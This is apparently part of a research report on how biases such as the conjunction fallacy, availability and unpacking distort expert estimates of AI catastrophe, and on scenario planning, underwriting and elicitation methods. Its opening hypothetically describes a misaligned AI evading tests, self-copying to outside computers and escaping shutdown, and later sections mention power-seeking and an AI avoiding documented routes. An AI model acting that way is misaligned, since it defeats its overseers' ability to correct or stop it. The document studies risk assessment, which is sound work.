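Suppose a loss-of-control story has five steps. A company builds an AI system that can do research without help, the system's goals differ from the intended ones, the company's tests miss the difference, the system copies itself to outside computers, and the company fails to shut the copies down. An expert gives each step an 80% chance, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole story is then:

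0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Each step in the story is likely, but the whole story probably won't happen. If the writer adds that the escape takes place over a public holiday, a detail with a 5% chance given everything else, the story's probability falls from about 32% to 1.6%. Many readers would still find the longer version more convincing, because the holiday explains why nobody noticed.

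The multiplication works only if each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If the expert had judged the five steps separately and given each 80%, the chance of the whole story could be anything from zero to 80%. It would be 80% if the steps always happened or failed together, and zero if exactly one step, not always the same one, failed each time.

The 33% is also the chance of only one route to the harm, and there may be others. If any of twenty unrelated mishaps could cause a harm, and each has a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, which is also about 33%. None of the twenty would make a gripping story. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, warned that people who judge probability by building scenarios will rate the success of a plan with a few likely steps as more probable than an equally probable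 failure that can happen in many unlikely ways.

### Why an added cause raises the estimate

Every future that contains an earthquake and a flood also contains a flood. An event combined with a cause can therefore never be more probable than the event alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Tversky and Kahneman found that people often break this rule, including professional forecasters. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

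The forecasters made a smaller error about oil. They gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, but gave the same fall together with a dramatic price rise a 0.36% chance. Among 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. A diplomatic break looks quite probable if Soviet troops have just entered Poland. That higher probability then raises people's estimate that both events will happen, even though the invasion was unlikely.

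Another of their experiments isolated the effect of a causal link between details. They told students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the second answer instead said that a different man, Mr G., was over 55, only 29% chose it.

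Motives have a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, the share was 50%. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect if it offers a reasonable explanation, seems fairly likely in itself and is not obvious beforehand.

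The standard loss-of-control story gives the AI system a motive of this sort, since shutdown would interfere with its goals. Someone who accepts instrumental convergence will probably find the motive fairly likely, so stating it may raise their estimate by more than it should. But the motive will seem unlikely to someone who rejects the hypothesis, so stating it may have no effect on them or make them more skeptical. A detailed narrative could therefore widen a structural disagreement.

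The forecasters in Istanbul have a decent defence, because each saw only one version of the question and so none of them contradicted themselves. A forecaster who had not thought of an invasion could sensibly raise the estimate when reminded of it, in which case the 0.14% was too low. The two averages cannot both be right, but we cannot tell from them which one to correct.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a broader objection, which Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. He argued that many such errors can be "made to disappear" if researchers ask about frequencies (how many men out of 100) instead of probabilities. Assessors should use that wording where they can, as in estimating how many of 1,000 phishing attempts succeed. It helps less with a unique event, such as the arrival of superhuman AI, because there are no similar cases to count.

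### What comes easily to mind

"Availability" is psychologists' term for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This is often a good guide because people tend to remember common things, but they also remember dramatic or recent ones.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) described studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. Participants thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, though diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed as many people as stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many. Two newspapers from opposite coasts had similar biases, printing about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease. Slovic and colleagues did not conclude that the papers had caused the errors, since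 editors may also print what readers already care about.

Availability can also make people underestimate a danger. Slovic and colleagues cite research on flood plain residents, who treated the largest recent flood as roughly the worst that could happen. Decades of films have made an AI takeover easy to picture, but nobody has lived through one. It is therefore hard to predict whether availability will raise or lower an expert's estimate, and two experts on the same panel may err in opposite directions.

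An event can also become easier to imagine, and so seem more likely, because people have just been told to imagine it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to picture the result of the 1976 American presidential election shortly before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more likely to predict that he would win than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues reported in 1993 that people would pay more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause, although the broader policy also covers terrorism.

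The most useful experiment for a scenario assessor is one that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran in 1978 and Slovic and colleagues later summarised. Participants saw a fault tree of reasons a car won't start and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw a tree with three of the six removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved those branches' share into "all other problems".

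| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share consistent with the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see. The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive to what was missing as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. Still, the groups were small, and even the mechanics moved less than half. In a second study, people who saw a pruned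 tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

An assessor estimating a residual faces the same task as the people with the pruned tree. The first pruned group answered as if the tree covered 86% of the problem, but the full-tree group's answers implied coverage of about 53%. In the earlier example, where a system passes only if coverage is above two-thirds, an assessor who made the same error would pass a system that should fail.

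Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect missing causes. People might not think of them (availability), might be unsure which branch a cause belonged to, or might be responding to the credibility of the source. Availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and ambiguous branches sometimes made the problem worse. Clearer category names would therefore help an AI assessor somewhat, but would not bring missing scenarios to mind.

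### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, brought many of these results under one account. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description, or hypothesis, has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is:

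P(H, A) = s(H) ÷ [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is support. Unpacking a hypothesis means listing the specific possibilities inside it, and this usually increases its support because people recall things they had overlooked. Suppose "AI causes a week-long blackout" has a support of 2 and "no such blackout" has 8. The judged probability is 20%. Now split the blackout into a cyberattack, a faulty demand forecast and other causes, with supports of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The total support for a blackout rises to 3, and the judged probability becomes 3 ÷ 11, or 27%, although nobody has learned anything new about power grids.

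The same process explains totals above 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each has a support of 4 when named. A person judging the probability of one outcome lumps the other two into a vague "something else", with a support of perhaps 6 instead of 8. Each outcome then gets a probability of 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 40%, and the three add up to 120%.

Naming an outcome can raise people's estimates of it even when they have no reason to take the naming as a hint that the outcome matters. In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was obviously arbitrary, but the estimates still added up to more than 100%. They also found that the excess is larger for probabilities than for frequencies, which partly supports Gigerenzer.

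Under the formula, the probabilities of two complementary hypotheses should always add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals above and below that, so the theory needs some amendment. More important for an assessor, a two-way question can hide the bias. If an expert gives catastrophe 30% and no catastrophe 70%, the total is 100%, even if the 30% came from considering a long list of disasters and no list of ways to avert them.

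### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Consultants often recommend scenario exercises to reduce overconfidence, on the theory that people who imagine many futures will be less sure of any one of them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises them in the Bet On It blog post *Mind Wide Open*.

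Tetlock had the experts imagine in detail how Canada might break up and how the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards they rated nearly every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for the Canadian question added up to 158% on average. Their forecasts also became less accurate, because they had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen.

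Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and hold them tentatively. Foxes generally forecast better, but in these exercises the foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most affected. They knew enough to think of a plausible route to almost any outcome and were open-minded enough to take it seriously, while the hedgehogs dismissed the odder possibilities.

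This is awkward for anyone assembling an AI panel, because an open-minded specialist is the obvious person to invite. Filling the panel with hedgehogs would create a different problem. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Such experts may resist a far-fetched story but may also dismiss a real near miss.

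### Doubts about vividness

Vividness, meaning colourful language and striking pictures, may matter less than people assume. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and concluded that the effect of vivid presentation on judgement was weak, if it existed at all. This is consistent with the results from Istanbul, where the "story" was a single flat sentence and the forecasters responded to the cause it added. An assessor who deletes the adjectives from a scenario but keeps the chain of causes has therefore probably left the more harmful part in place.

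Unpacking can also correct a mistake. The students with the pruned tree gave too little weight to ignition faults because nobody had mentioned them, and a more detailed tree would have improved their answers. Tetlock's experts made the opposite mistake, giving too much weight to the possibilities described to them. The difference may be that ignition faults are common, so mentioning them reminded the students of real experience, while Canadian provinces rarely secede, so the experts had only a story to go on. People also have little experience of loss of control, though that alone doesn't make it improbable.

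These experiments concerned diplomacy, elections, floods and cars, so applying them to AI is an inference. It calls for caution, because eight weeks of arguments about AI catastrophe hardly moved the sceptics' estimates in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. People with a settled view may be fairly resistant to detailed accounts of disaster, in which case the danger is greatest for panellists still making up their minds.

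### Checks an assessor can run

The simplest check is whether an expert's probabilities for a complete set of outcomes add up to 100%. If they total 158%, the assessor can divide each one by 1.58, which lowers an outcome rated at 40% to about 25%. Showing the expert the total and asking for revisions is better, because division leaves the outcome imagined in the most detail overrated relative to the others.

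There is some evidence for this check. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a forecasting tournament whose participants got less than an hour of training a year. Some learned to develop scenarios, which included making the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, and others learned to use base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. Collins calls the training a rare exception, because attempts to train people out of their biases generally fail. But the scenario course also covered assumptions and best and worst cases, so its results cannot show how much this check contributed.

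The check needs adapting for rare catastrophes. The forecasters in Istanbul more than tripled an estimate, but it was still below half a percent, so adding up the probabilities would not have revealed a problem. An assessor can instead ask experts to suppose that a catastrophe has happened and to divide 100 points among the routes that might have caused it, including "other". A vivid scenario can then gain points only if other routes lose them. This constrains the shares but not the overall probability of a catastrophe. When estimating that probability, experts should also list the ways a catastrophe might be averted, in as much detail as the ways it might happen.

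Assessors can test whether a story is inflating an estimate by giving half the panel a bare version and half a detailed one. The bare version might read "an AI system runs for a month outside its developer's control", while the detailed one adds the motive and the method of escape. The detailed version can't be more probable than the bare one, so a higher estimate for it signals an error. Tversky and Kahneman revealed the error with this design, but they had 115 forecasters. In a panel of ten, one unusual expert could produce the difference. A small panel would do better to show each expert some scenarios bare and others detailed, then discuss the scenarios with the largest gaps. Showing everyone both versions side by side is easier but less reliable, since most of the students made the heart-attack error with both statements in front of them.

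Before giving any number, each expert can also name several ordinary routes to the same harm. For a long blackout, these might include an untested software update or an operator who trusted a wrong forecast. The fault-tree experiments support this indirectly, since people gave ignition faults a sensible share when the tree listed them. But whoever drew the full tree already knew about ignition faults, and AI experts may fail to think of the routes that matter. Tetlock found that longer lists also tend to inflate totals, so experts need to do the 100-point exercise as well.

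Finally, an assessor can choose the scenarios before anyone writes them up. Each candidate would be described in a single line of similar length, much like the combinations of actor, target and attack in SaferAI's grid. Even a long narrative such as *AI 2027* would be reduced to one line. None of the experiments above tested this rule, but it follows from their results and takes almost no effort. However, a single line can be too vague to judge when the dispute is about mechanism. For example, "AI escapes control" could refer to a scheming agent or a runaway trading program. The line should therefore name the disputed mechanism and leave out the characters, dates and places.

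## Scenario planning and the dispute over giving scenarios probabilities

Scenario planners avoid inflated probabilities by not assigning probabilities at all. They write several contrasting stories about the future, treat each as possible, and check how a plan would turn out in each. Government agencies have worked this way since the 1950s, and companies since the late 1960s. Climate scientists also adopted the practice, then argued for two decades about whether to publish such stories without saying how likely they are.

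### Four futures on a grid

Herman Kahn pioneered scenario planning for the American military at RAND, and Pierre Wack led its use at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s, according to the LessWrong overview *Scenario planning*. Shell coped well when oil prices jumped in 1973, which drew other companies' attention. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenarios, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

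Planners usually begin by picking two factors that matter a great deal to the decision and that nobody can predict. They take two extreme values of each and write a story for each of the four combinations. Then they test their plans against all four stories. A plan is robust if it helps in all or most of the futures and is wasteful in none. Other plans help only in particular futures.

A government deciding how to spend an AI safety budget might choose the pace of AI progress and the capacity of institutions to absorb shocks:

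| | Institutions cope well | Institutions cope badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow AI progress** | Hospitals and power companies adopt AI gradually and fix faults as they find them | Criminals adopt AI tools, and old computer systems fail one after another |
| **Rapid AI progress** | Companies automate their research, and regulators stop them when tests go wrong | Companies automate their research faster than anyone can check the results |

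Training hospitals to work without computers for a week would help in most of these futures. Putting inspectors inside AI companies would help mainly in the bottom row. The government might therefore fund the hospital training first, without estimating any probabilities.

But the grid leaves out the dispute about mechanism. In the bottom right future, Lifland and colleagues would expect a misaligned system to build its own successors until people lose control. Kapoor and colleagues would expect serious accidents and attacks, with the damage depending on how resilient hospitals and power grids are. Both groups could accept the heading "rapid progress, weak institutions" and still disagree about what follows. The axes describe only conditions, so whoever writes the story has to choose the mechanism that connects those conditions to outcomes. A reader who sees only the finished grid may not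 notice that choice.

Planners could make the mechanism an axis, with "AI systems seek power" at one end and "AI systems do not seek power" at the other. This axis would either replace one of the two existing axes or double the grid from four futures to eight. Adding four disputed mechanisms to the existing two axes would make 2⁶ = 64 futures. Some combinations would also make little sense. For example, if power-seeking appears only in very capable systems, neither camp would believe in a future with slow progress and power-seeking AI.

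### Whether it improves decisions

Few people have tested scenario planning properly. Paul Schoemaker, one of its most cited advocates, called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal" in 2004. Frith and Tapinos (2020) complain that most writers assert that the method works but rarely show how any part of it leads to a particular result. Shell's success is a single case. A field study in 2001 found that firms using scenarios grew faster and made higher profits, but this may be because strong firms are more likely to take up scenario planning.

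Phadnis and colleagues found three experiments on scenarios and managers' judgement, all with students. Schoemaker's MBA students became less confident after using scenarios, giving wider ranges around their forecasts. Kuhn and Sniezek's psychology undergraduates became more confident about forecasts such as the murder rate in Chicago. Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker did not, which is a reason to trust their result more. In the third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf, scenarios made students less sensitive to how a problem was framed, and the students rated their own decisions more highly.

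Phadnis and colleagues then ran field experiments with people who make such decisions for a living. At three workshops, experts advised American transport agencies on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. They gave their recommendations beforehand, spent the morning on one scenario, and heard about the others in the afternoon. They answered the same questions after each stage.

The experts changed their advice or their confidence in most cases, 189 of 343 at a state transport department and 198 of 285 at an ocean port. Average confidence at the port barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814. The workshops had no control group, so some of these changes may only reflect how inconsistently people answer when asked the same question twice in a week.

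The experts also became more favorable toward investments that had done well in the scenario they had worked on, and less favorable toward those that had done badly, so whoever writes the scenarios can shift the experts' advice. After seeing several scenarios, experts preferred more flexible investments. That seems sensible, but no one will know for decades whether the flexible choices were better.

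A workshop's results also depend on who attends. The organisers picked these experts for their knowledge of the region, and made sure that shippers, carriers and planners worked on every scenario. Sixteen employees of an AI company would probably choose different axes from sixteen hospital managers, and neither group would find its own choice odd.

Critics also complain that scenario planners can never be wrong, because if they publish four very different futures without probabilities, almost anything that happens will resemble one of them. Planners reply that they aim to widen people's thinking and shouldn't be judged as forecasters. This is a fair answer from a company that only wants to avoid staking everything on one oil price. But researchers can also test whether scenarios widen people's thinking, and the two student experiments on confidence point in opposite directions. In Tetlock's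 exercises, experts took more possibilities seriously and their forecasts got worse.

Scenarios that broaden people's thinking are of little use unless they reach decision-makers. In *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) describe managers at an American transport company who had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to show their scenarios to top executives. One engineer feared that the scenarios would "come across as fiction".

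The planners' reply is weaker for a risk assessor, who has to leave most scenarios out. An assessor who spends a month modelling a scenario must think it likely enough, given its severity, to justify the time. If the assessor doesn't state probabilities, others can't challenge the rough judgement of likelihood behind that choice.

### The IPCC's forty scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, faced this problem in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* of 2000. Six modelling teams produced 40 quantitative scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, grouped into four families that formed roughly a two-by-two grid. Two families described a world growing more alike, and two described a world of separate regions. Within each pair, one family put more weight on protecting the environment.

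Annual emissions in 2100 were about 5 billion tonnes of carbon in one illustrative scenario and about 30 billion in another. The IPCC called all the scenarios "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". It also called the illustrative ones "equally sound", which did not mean equally likely.

In May 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to leaving scenarios without probabilities. He argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that people have to assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Supporters of probabilities also warned that if experts supplied none, politicians would make up their own to suit their purposes.

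In July, two of the scientists behind the scenarios, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Later that month, two climate scientists who needed probabilities for a warming forecast treated 35 of the emissions scenarios as equally likely. The warning had come true within weeks, although researchers, not politicians, had supplied the missing probabilities.

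Giving every scenario equal weight is not neutral, because a storyline's probability then depends on how many versions of it the modellers wrote. Suppose a set of 40 scenarios has 16 versions of one storyline and 8 of each of three others. Weighting the scenarios equally gives the first storyline a probability of 40%, while weighting the storylines equally gives it 25%. Neither figure is based on evidence. Someone assessing AI risks who writes five variants of a cyberattack and one of loss of control, and then averages over the set, makes the same mistake.

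Most later studies used only two or three of the 40 scenarios. Scenario writers have long known that people given a high, a middle and a low case tend to treat the middle one as the forecast, so many writers avoid presenting an odd number of scenarios.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) gave a fuller defence in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They accepted that probabilities work well for confined problems, where analysts can predict first and act afterwards. But they argued that climate policy involves deep uncertainty, in which people do not know or cannot agree on the models, their input probabilities, or the values for ranking the results. A consensus probability could therefore be badly wrong and lead governments to prepare for too narrow a range of futures.

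Lempert and colleagues also doubted that expert probabilities would stop politicians from choosing convenient numbers, because decision-makers find experts most credible when their numbers fit what the decision-makers already want. They preferred to start with the available policies and look for the conditions under which each would fail. An analyst might then report that one policy beats another whenever strong warming is more likely than weak warming, and let readers judge which is more likely.

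Lempert and colleagues conceded that the older approach is probably more useful when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. An AI assessor who can build only five models is partly in that position. The assessor can look for safeguards that help in many futures, but still has to choose which futures to examine.

A further argument against probabilities is that it is often unclear which futures a detailed scenario covers. Taken literally, a scenario that specifies the growth rate, the population and the leading energy technology has a probability near zero. It can have a useful probability only if it stands for all similar futures, and then someone has to decide which futures are similar enough to count. This is much easier for a single quantity. Experts can estimate the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed 30 billion tonnes, but "a world of self-reliant regions"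 could mean different things to each of them. Similarly, AI experts can more easily give probabilities for when a company will automate its own research than for "AI escapes control", unless someone first defines which events count as an escape.

Some researchers have asked experts for the missing probabilities anyway. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) stated their conclusion in the title of their expert assessment, *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*.

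### How a high-emissions pathway became "business as usual"

Climate modellers later moved to a new set of pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches by 2100. As Hausfather (2019) explains in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, a sizeable share of climate impact studies came to focus on it, and people often called it "business as usual". This label suggests that the world will probably follow RCP8.5 without a concerted effort to cut emissions. But several researchers thought its emissions were implausibly high, partly because it includes a large expansion of coal use.

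Hausfather and Peters (2020) took this criticism to a wide audience in *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*. They urged people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines would produce better policy.

The climate scientist Michael Mann disputed their account in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. Hausfather had recently argued that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming, which Mann (2020) contrasted with the 3–5°C typically cited from past IPCC projections. In *BAU wow wow*, on the blog RealClimate, Gavin (2020) was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but called the change "not very substantive".

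Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the RCP8.5 pathway itself, describing it as "neither problematic nor misleading" in the full title of their *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*. Defenders could point out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed close to RCP8.5. That is relevant for the next few decades but is weaker evidence about 2100, because the pathways start close together and separate later.

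In a 2020 letter, *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, researchers at Victoria University of Wellington, the Dutch institute Deltares and RAND opposed relying on either approach for climate risk assessment. A coastal engineer has good reason to agree, since a sea wall that copes only with the most likely rise in sea level may fail. But a study that presented RCP8.5 as the expected future would mislead the same engineer. RCP8.5 can be a useful test of a sea wall even if it is a poor forecast, so readers need to know whether a study is using it as a test or a forecast.

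Warning a scenario's first readers that it is extreme may not stop later readers from misunderstanding it. In 2003, consultants wrote a worst-case scenario of abrupt climate change, including 400 million migrants by 2020, for a planning office in the US Defense Department. The office understood that it was an extreme case, but after it reached the press in 2004, some journalists treated it as a secret that the government had suppressed because it called for urgent action. A small group may manage without probabilities if it can ask the authors what they meant, but outside readers of a published scenario cannot do that.

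### *AI 2027* as a single detailed story

Most scenario planners write several futures so that nobody mistakes one for a prediction. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, instead gives one detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, with dates and two endings. They said they were trying to predict what would happen, not recommending it.

This makes *AI 2027* easier to criticise than a typical scenario set. Forecasters can compare its dates with events. Its authors have since published revised dates. They also give probabilities for milestones, so readers can check the capability forecasts without deciding how likely the whole scenario is.

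The main criticism of *AI 2027* concerns what happens after its capability milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to hold back even a very capable AI, so they would reject much of the plot even if every capability date proved correct. The detail can also make the story feel more probable than its many steps allow. As with RCP8.5, people may remember the vivid path but forget the stated uncertainty about it. An assessor can use *AI 2027* as one candidate for the set, but should judge its dates separately from the mechanism by which capability leads to disaster.

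### Narrators and underwriters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose keeping scenario stories and adding probabilities, with different people responsible for each. Their model is terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers descriptions of attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and asks how much they would have to pay. The Atlanta description gives the street corner and the wind direction because insurers need to know which buildings would be affected.

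Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Writing a new story moves an event out of the last group, so that somebody can estimate its cost. The process runs in rounds:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. A community of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
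3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the figures into a revised estimate of the known risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes another story and starts again.

The loss model comes from insurance mathematics. Catastrophes of a given type arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss Z. If N(t) of them happen by time t, the total loss is:

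X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The expected loss per year is λ × ξ, where λ is the average number of losses per year and ξ is the average size of a loss. A catastrophe that happens on average once in 50 years and costs $50 billion has an expected cost of 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion a year.

An analyst who studies only past events will miss most of this. Carpenter and colleagues suppose that such an analyst notices an imagined risk with probability π, and so on average underestimates the expected loss by:

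(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If π is 25%, the analyst misses $750 million of the $1 billion a year. The shortfalls add up across types of catastrophe. This gives a dollar cost for leaving out a scenario, provided the underwriters' figures are about right.

Carpenter and colleagues insist on separating the people who write scenarios from the underwriters who estimate their probability, because people who write catastrophe scenarios professionally may come to overestimate how likely they are. Underwriters who did not write a scenario are freer to call it far-fetched. Suppose the writers of a scenario with a $50 billion loss think it would happen once in 20 years, and the underwriters think once in 500. The expected loss is $2.5 billion a year by the writers' estimate and $100 million a year by the underwriters'. An inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a useful technology.

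Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters works only if the underwriters are less alarmed than the writers, and rightly so. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that frightened underwriters could push the estimate over a regulator's limit, and that an analyst who had never heard the story might then do better. They also hold that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios, which is too generous. If the true expected loss is $1 billion a year and the underwriters estimate $5 billion, they are wrong by $4 billion, while an analyst who ignored most of the risk and estimated $250 million is wrong by $750 million.

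The two groups are also less independent than they look, since the underwriters read the writers' story. Carpenter and colleagues want stories rich in causes and details, partly because these show where somebody could have stepped in. Details help people estimate the damage, but Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters gave higher probabilities when a single sentence supplied a cause, and a long story supplies many causes. An assessor could give the full story to the people estimating the damage, then show other people only a line or two and ask them how often any event of that general type would happen. This would also avoid asking for the probability of a bomb on one particular street corner, which is practically zero.

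Disagreement about the basic mechanisms comes up again when someone chooses the underwriters. A panel that rejects power-seeking as a mechanism will give a loss-of-control scenario a rate near zero, while a panel that accepts it might give one chance in ten. Averaging the two rates would hide the disagreement, so the agency would do better to publish both, with each panel's view of the mechanism.

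Carpenter and colleagues list other weaknesses. Their basic model treats catastrophes as independent, but real attacks tend to come in clusters because one discovery makes several possible. A misaligned AI might avoid the routes that people had written about, so some stories might have to stay private. However many stories the agency commissions, some catastrophes will remain unimagined, so the assessor still needs to estimate the residual.

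Carpenter and colleagues have described the process but not tried it out. The Treasury exercise covers only half of it, because insurers estimate the damage from an assumed attack but not how often such attacks will occur, which is the harder question for AI. Underwriters can check their hurricane rates against long records of storms, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, so an assessor would need some other way to find out whose probabilities to trust.

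## Testing experts and weighting them by their accuracy

Nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe until it is too late, but assessors can test the forecasters on quantities whose values are already known or soon will be. They then give more weight to the experts who judged their own uncertainty well. Researchers have used this method for volcanoes, nuclear safety and foodborne disease, and it has usually improved their estimates. Assessors have much less reason to trust it when the experts disagree about which mechanism is real.

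### Asking for a range, twice

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts. If an assessor instead phones a specialist for a best guess and is told "about 200 attacks a year", the assessor can't tell whether that means 180 to 220 or anything from 20 to 2,000.

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend asking each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. The limits come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For the probability of a single event, they drop the confidence question, since experts struggle to say how confident they are in a degree of belief.

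Experts choose their own level of confidence, so the analyst has to put the ranges on a common scale before comparing them. If b is the best guess, l the lower limit and m the expert's confidence in percent, the lower end of an 80% range is:

b − (b − l) × 80 ÷ m

The upper end works the same way. An expert who expects 40 attacks and is 60% confident that the number will fall between 20 and 80 ends up with a range of about 13 to 93.

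Most procedures also ask each expert twice. The best known is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s and Saeri and colleagues used. Its anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others. In the classic form, the experts' only contact is through a facilitator's summaries, and the organisers expect the answers to converge. But there is no agreed definition of convergence, and Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) report in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* that researchers have accepted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as a consensus.

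The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method that grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government. Experts answer privately, see one another's anonymous answers, and discuss them with a facilitator. They use the discussion to share evidence and find out whether they read the question differently, and they don't have to agree. They then answer privately again, and the analyst combines the second answers with a formula. Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background data until the discussion so that the whole panel doesn't anchor on the same figure.

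| Method | Contact between experts | Second answer | How the answers are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries only | Yes, often over several rounds | Convergence, or an average after a fixed number of rounds |
| IDEA | Anonymous answers, then discussion | Yes, once | An average, sometimes weighted |
| Cooke's classical model | None required | Not required | An average weighted by test scores |

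Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the method in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, using 14 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef. They assigned 76 participants at random to eight groups and later compared their estimates with the real figures. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved both. Some of the improvement came from catching plain mistakes. For example, one participant entered 60 for the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that surveyors would count per two-minute tow at one reef, then changed it to 0.6 during the discussion. The actual figure was 0.14. Participants' professional backgrounds didn't clearly predict who would do well, which is a good argument for testing experts instead of relying on their CVs.

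For a panel on AI catastrophe, IDEA has an advantage over any method that aims at consensus, because it leaves disagreement visible in the experts' second answers, at least until the analyst averages them. If half a panel says 0.1% and half says 20%, a facilitator who persuades everyone to agree on 5% has produced a number that nobody argued for. SaferAI used IDEA for the ransomware estimates in its cyber study.

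### Cooke's classical model

An equal average gives the best and worst judges on a panel the same weight. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, usually called the classical model. Experts answer the questions the assessor cares about and also calibration questions, typically ten or more, from their own field. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one calibration question was how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016.

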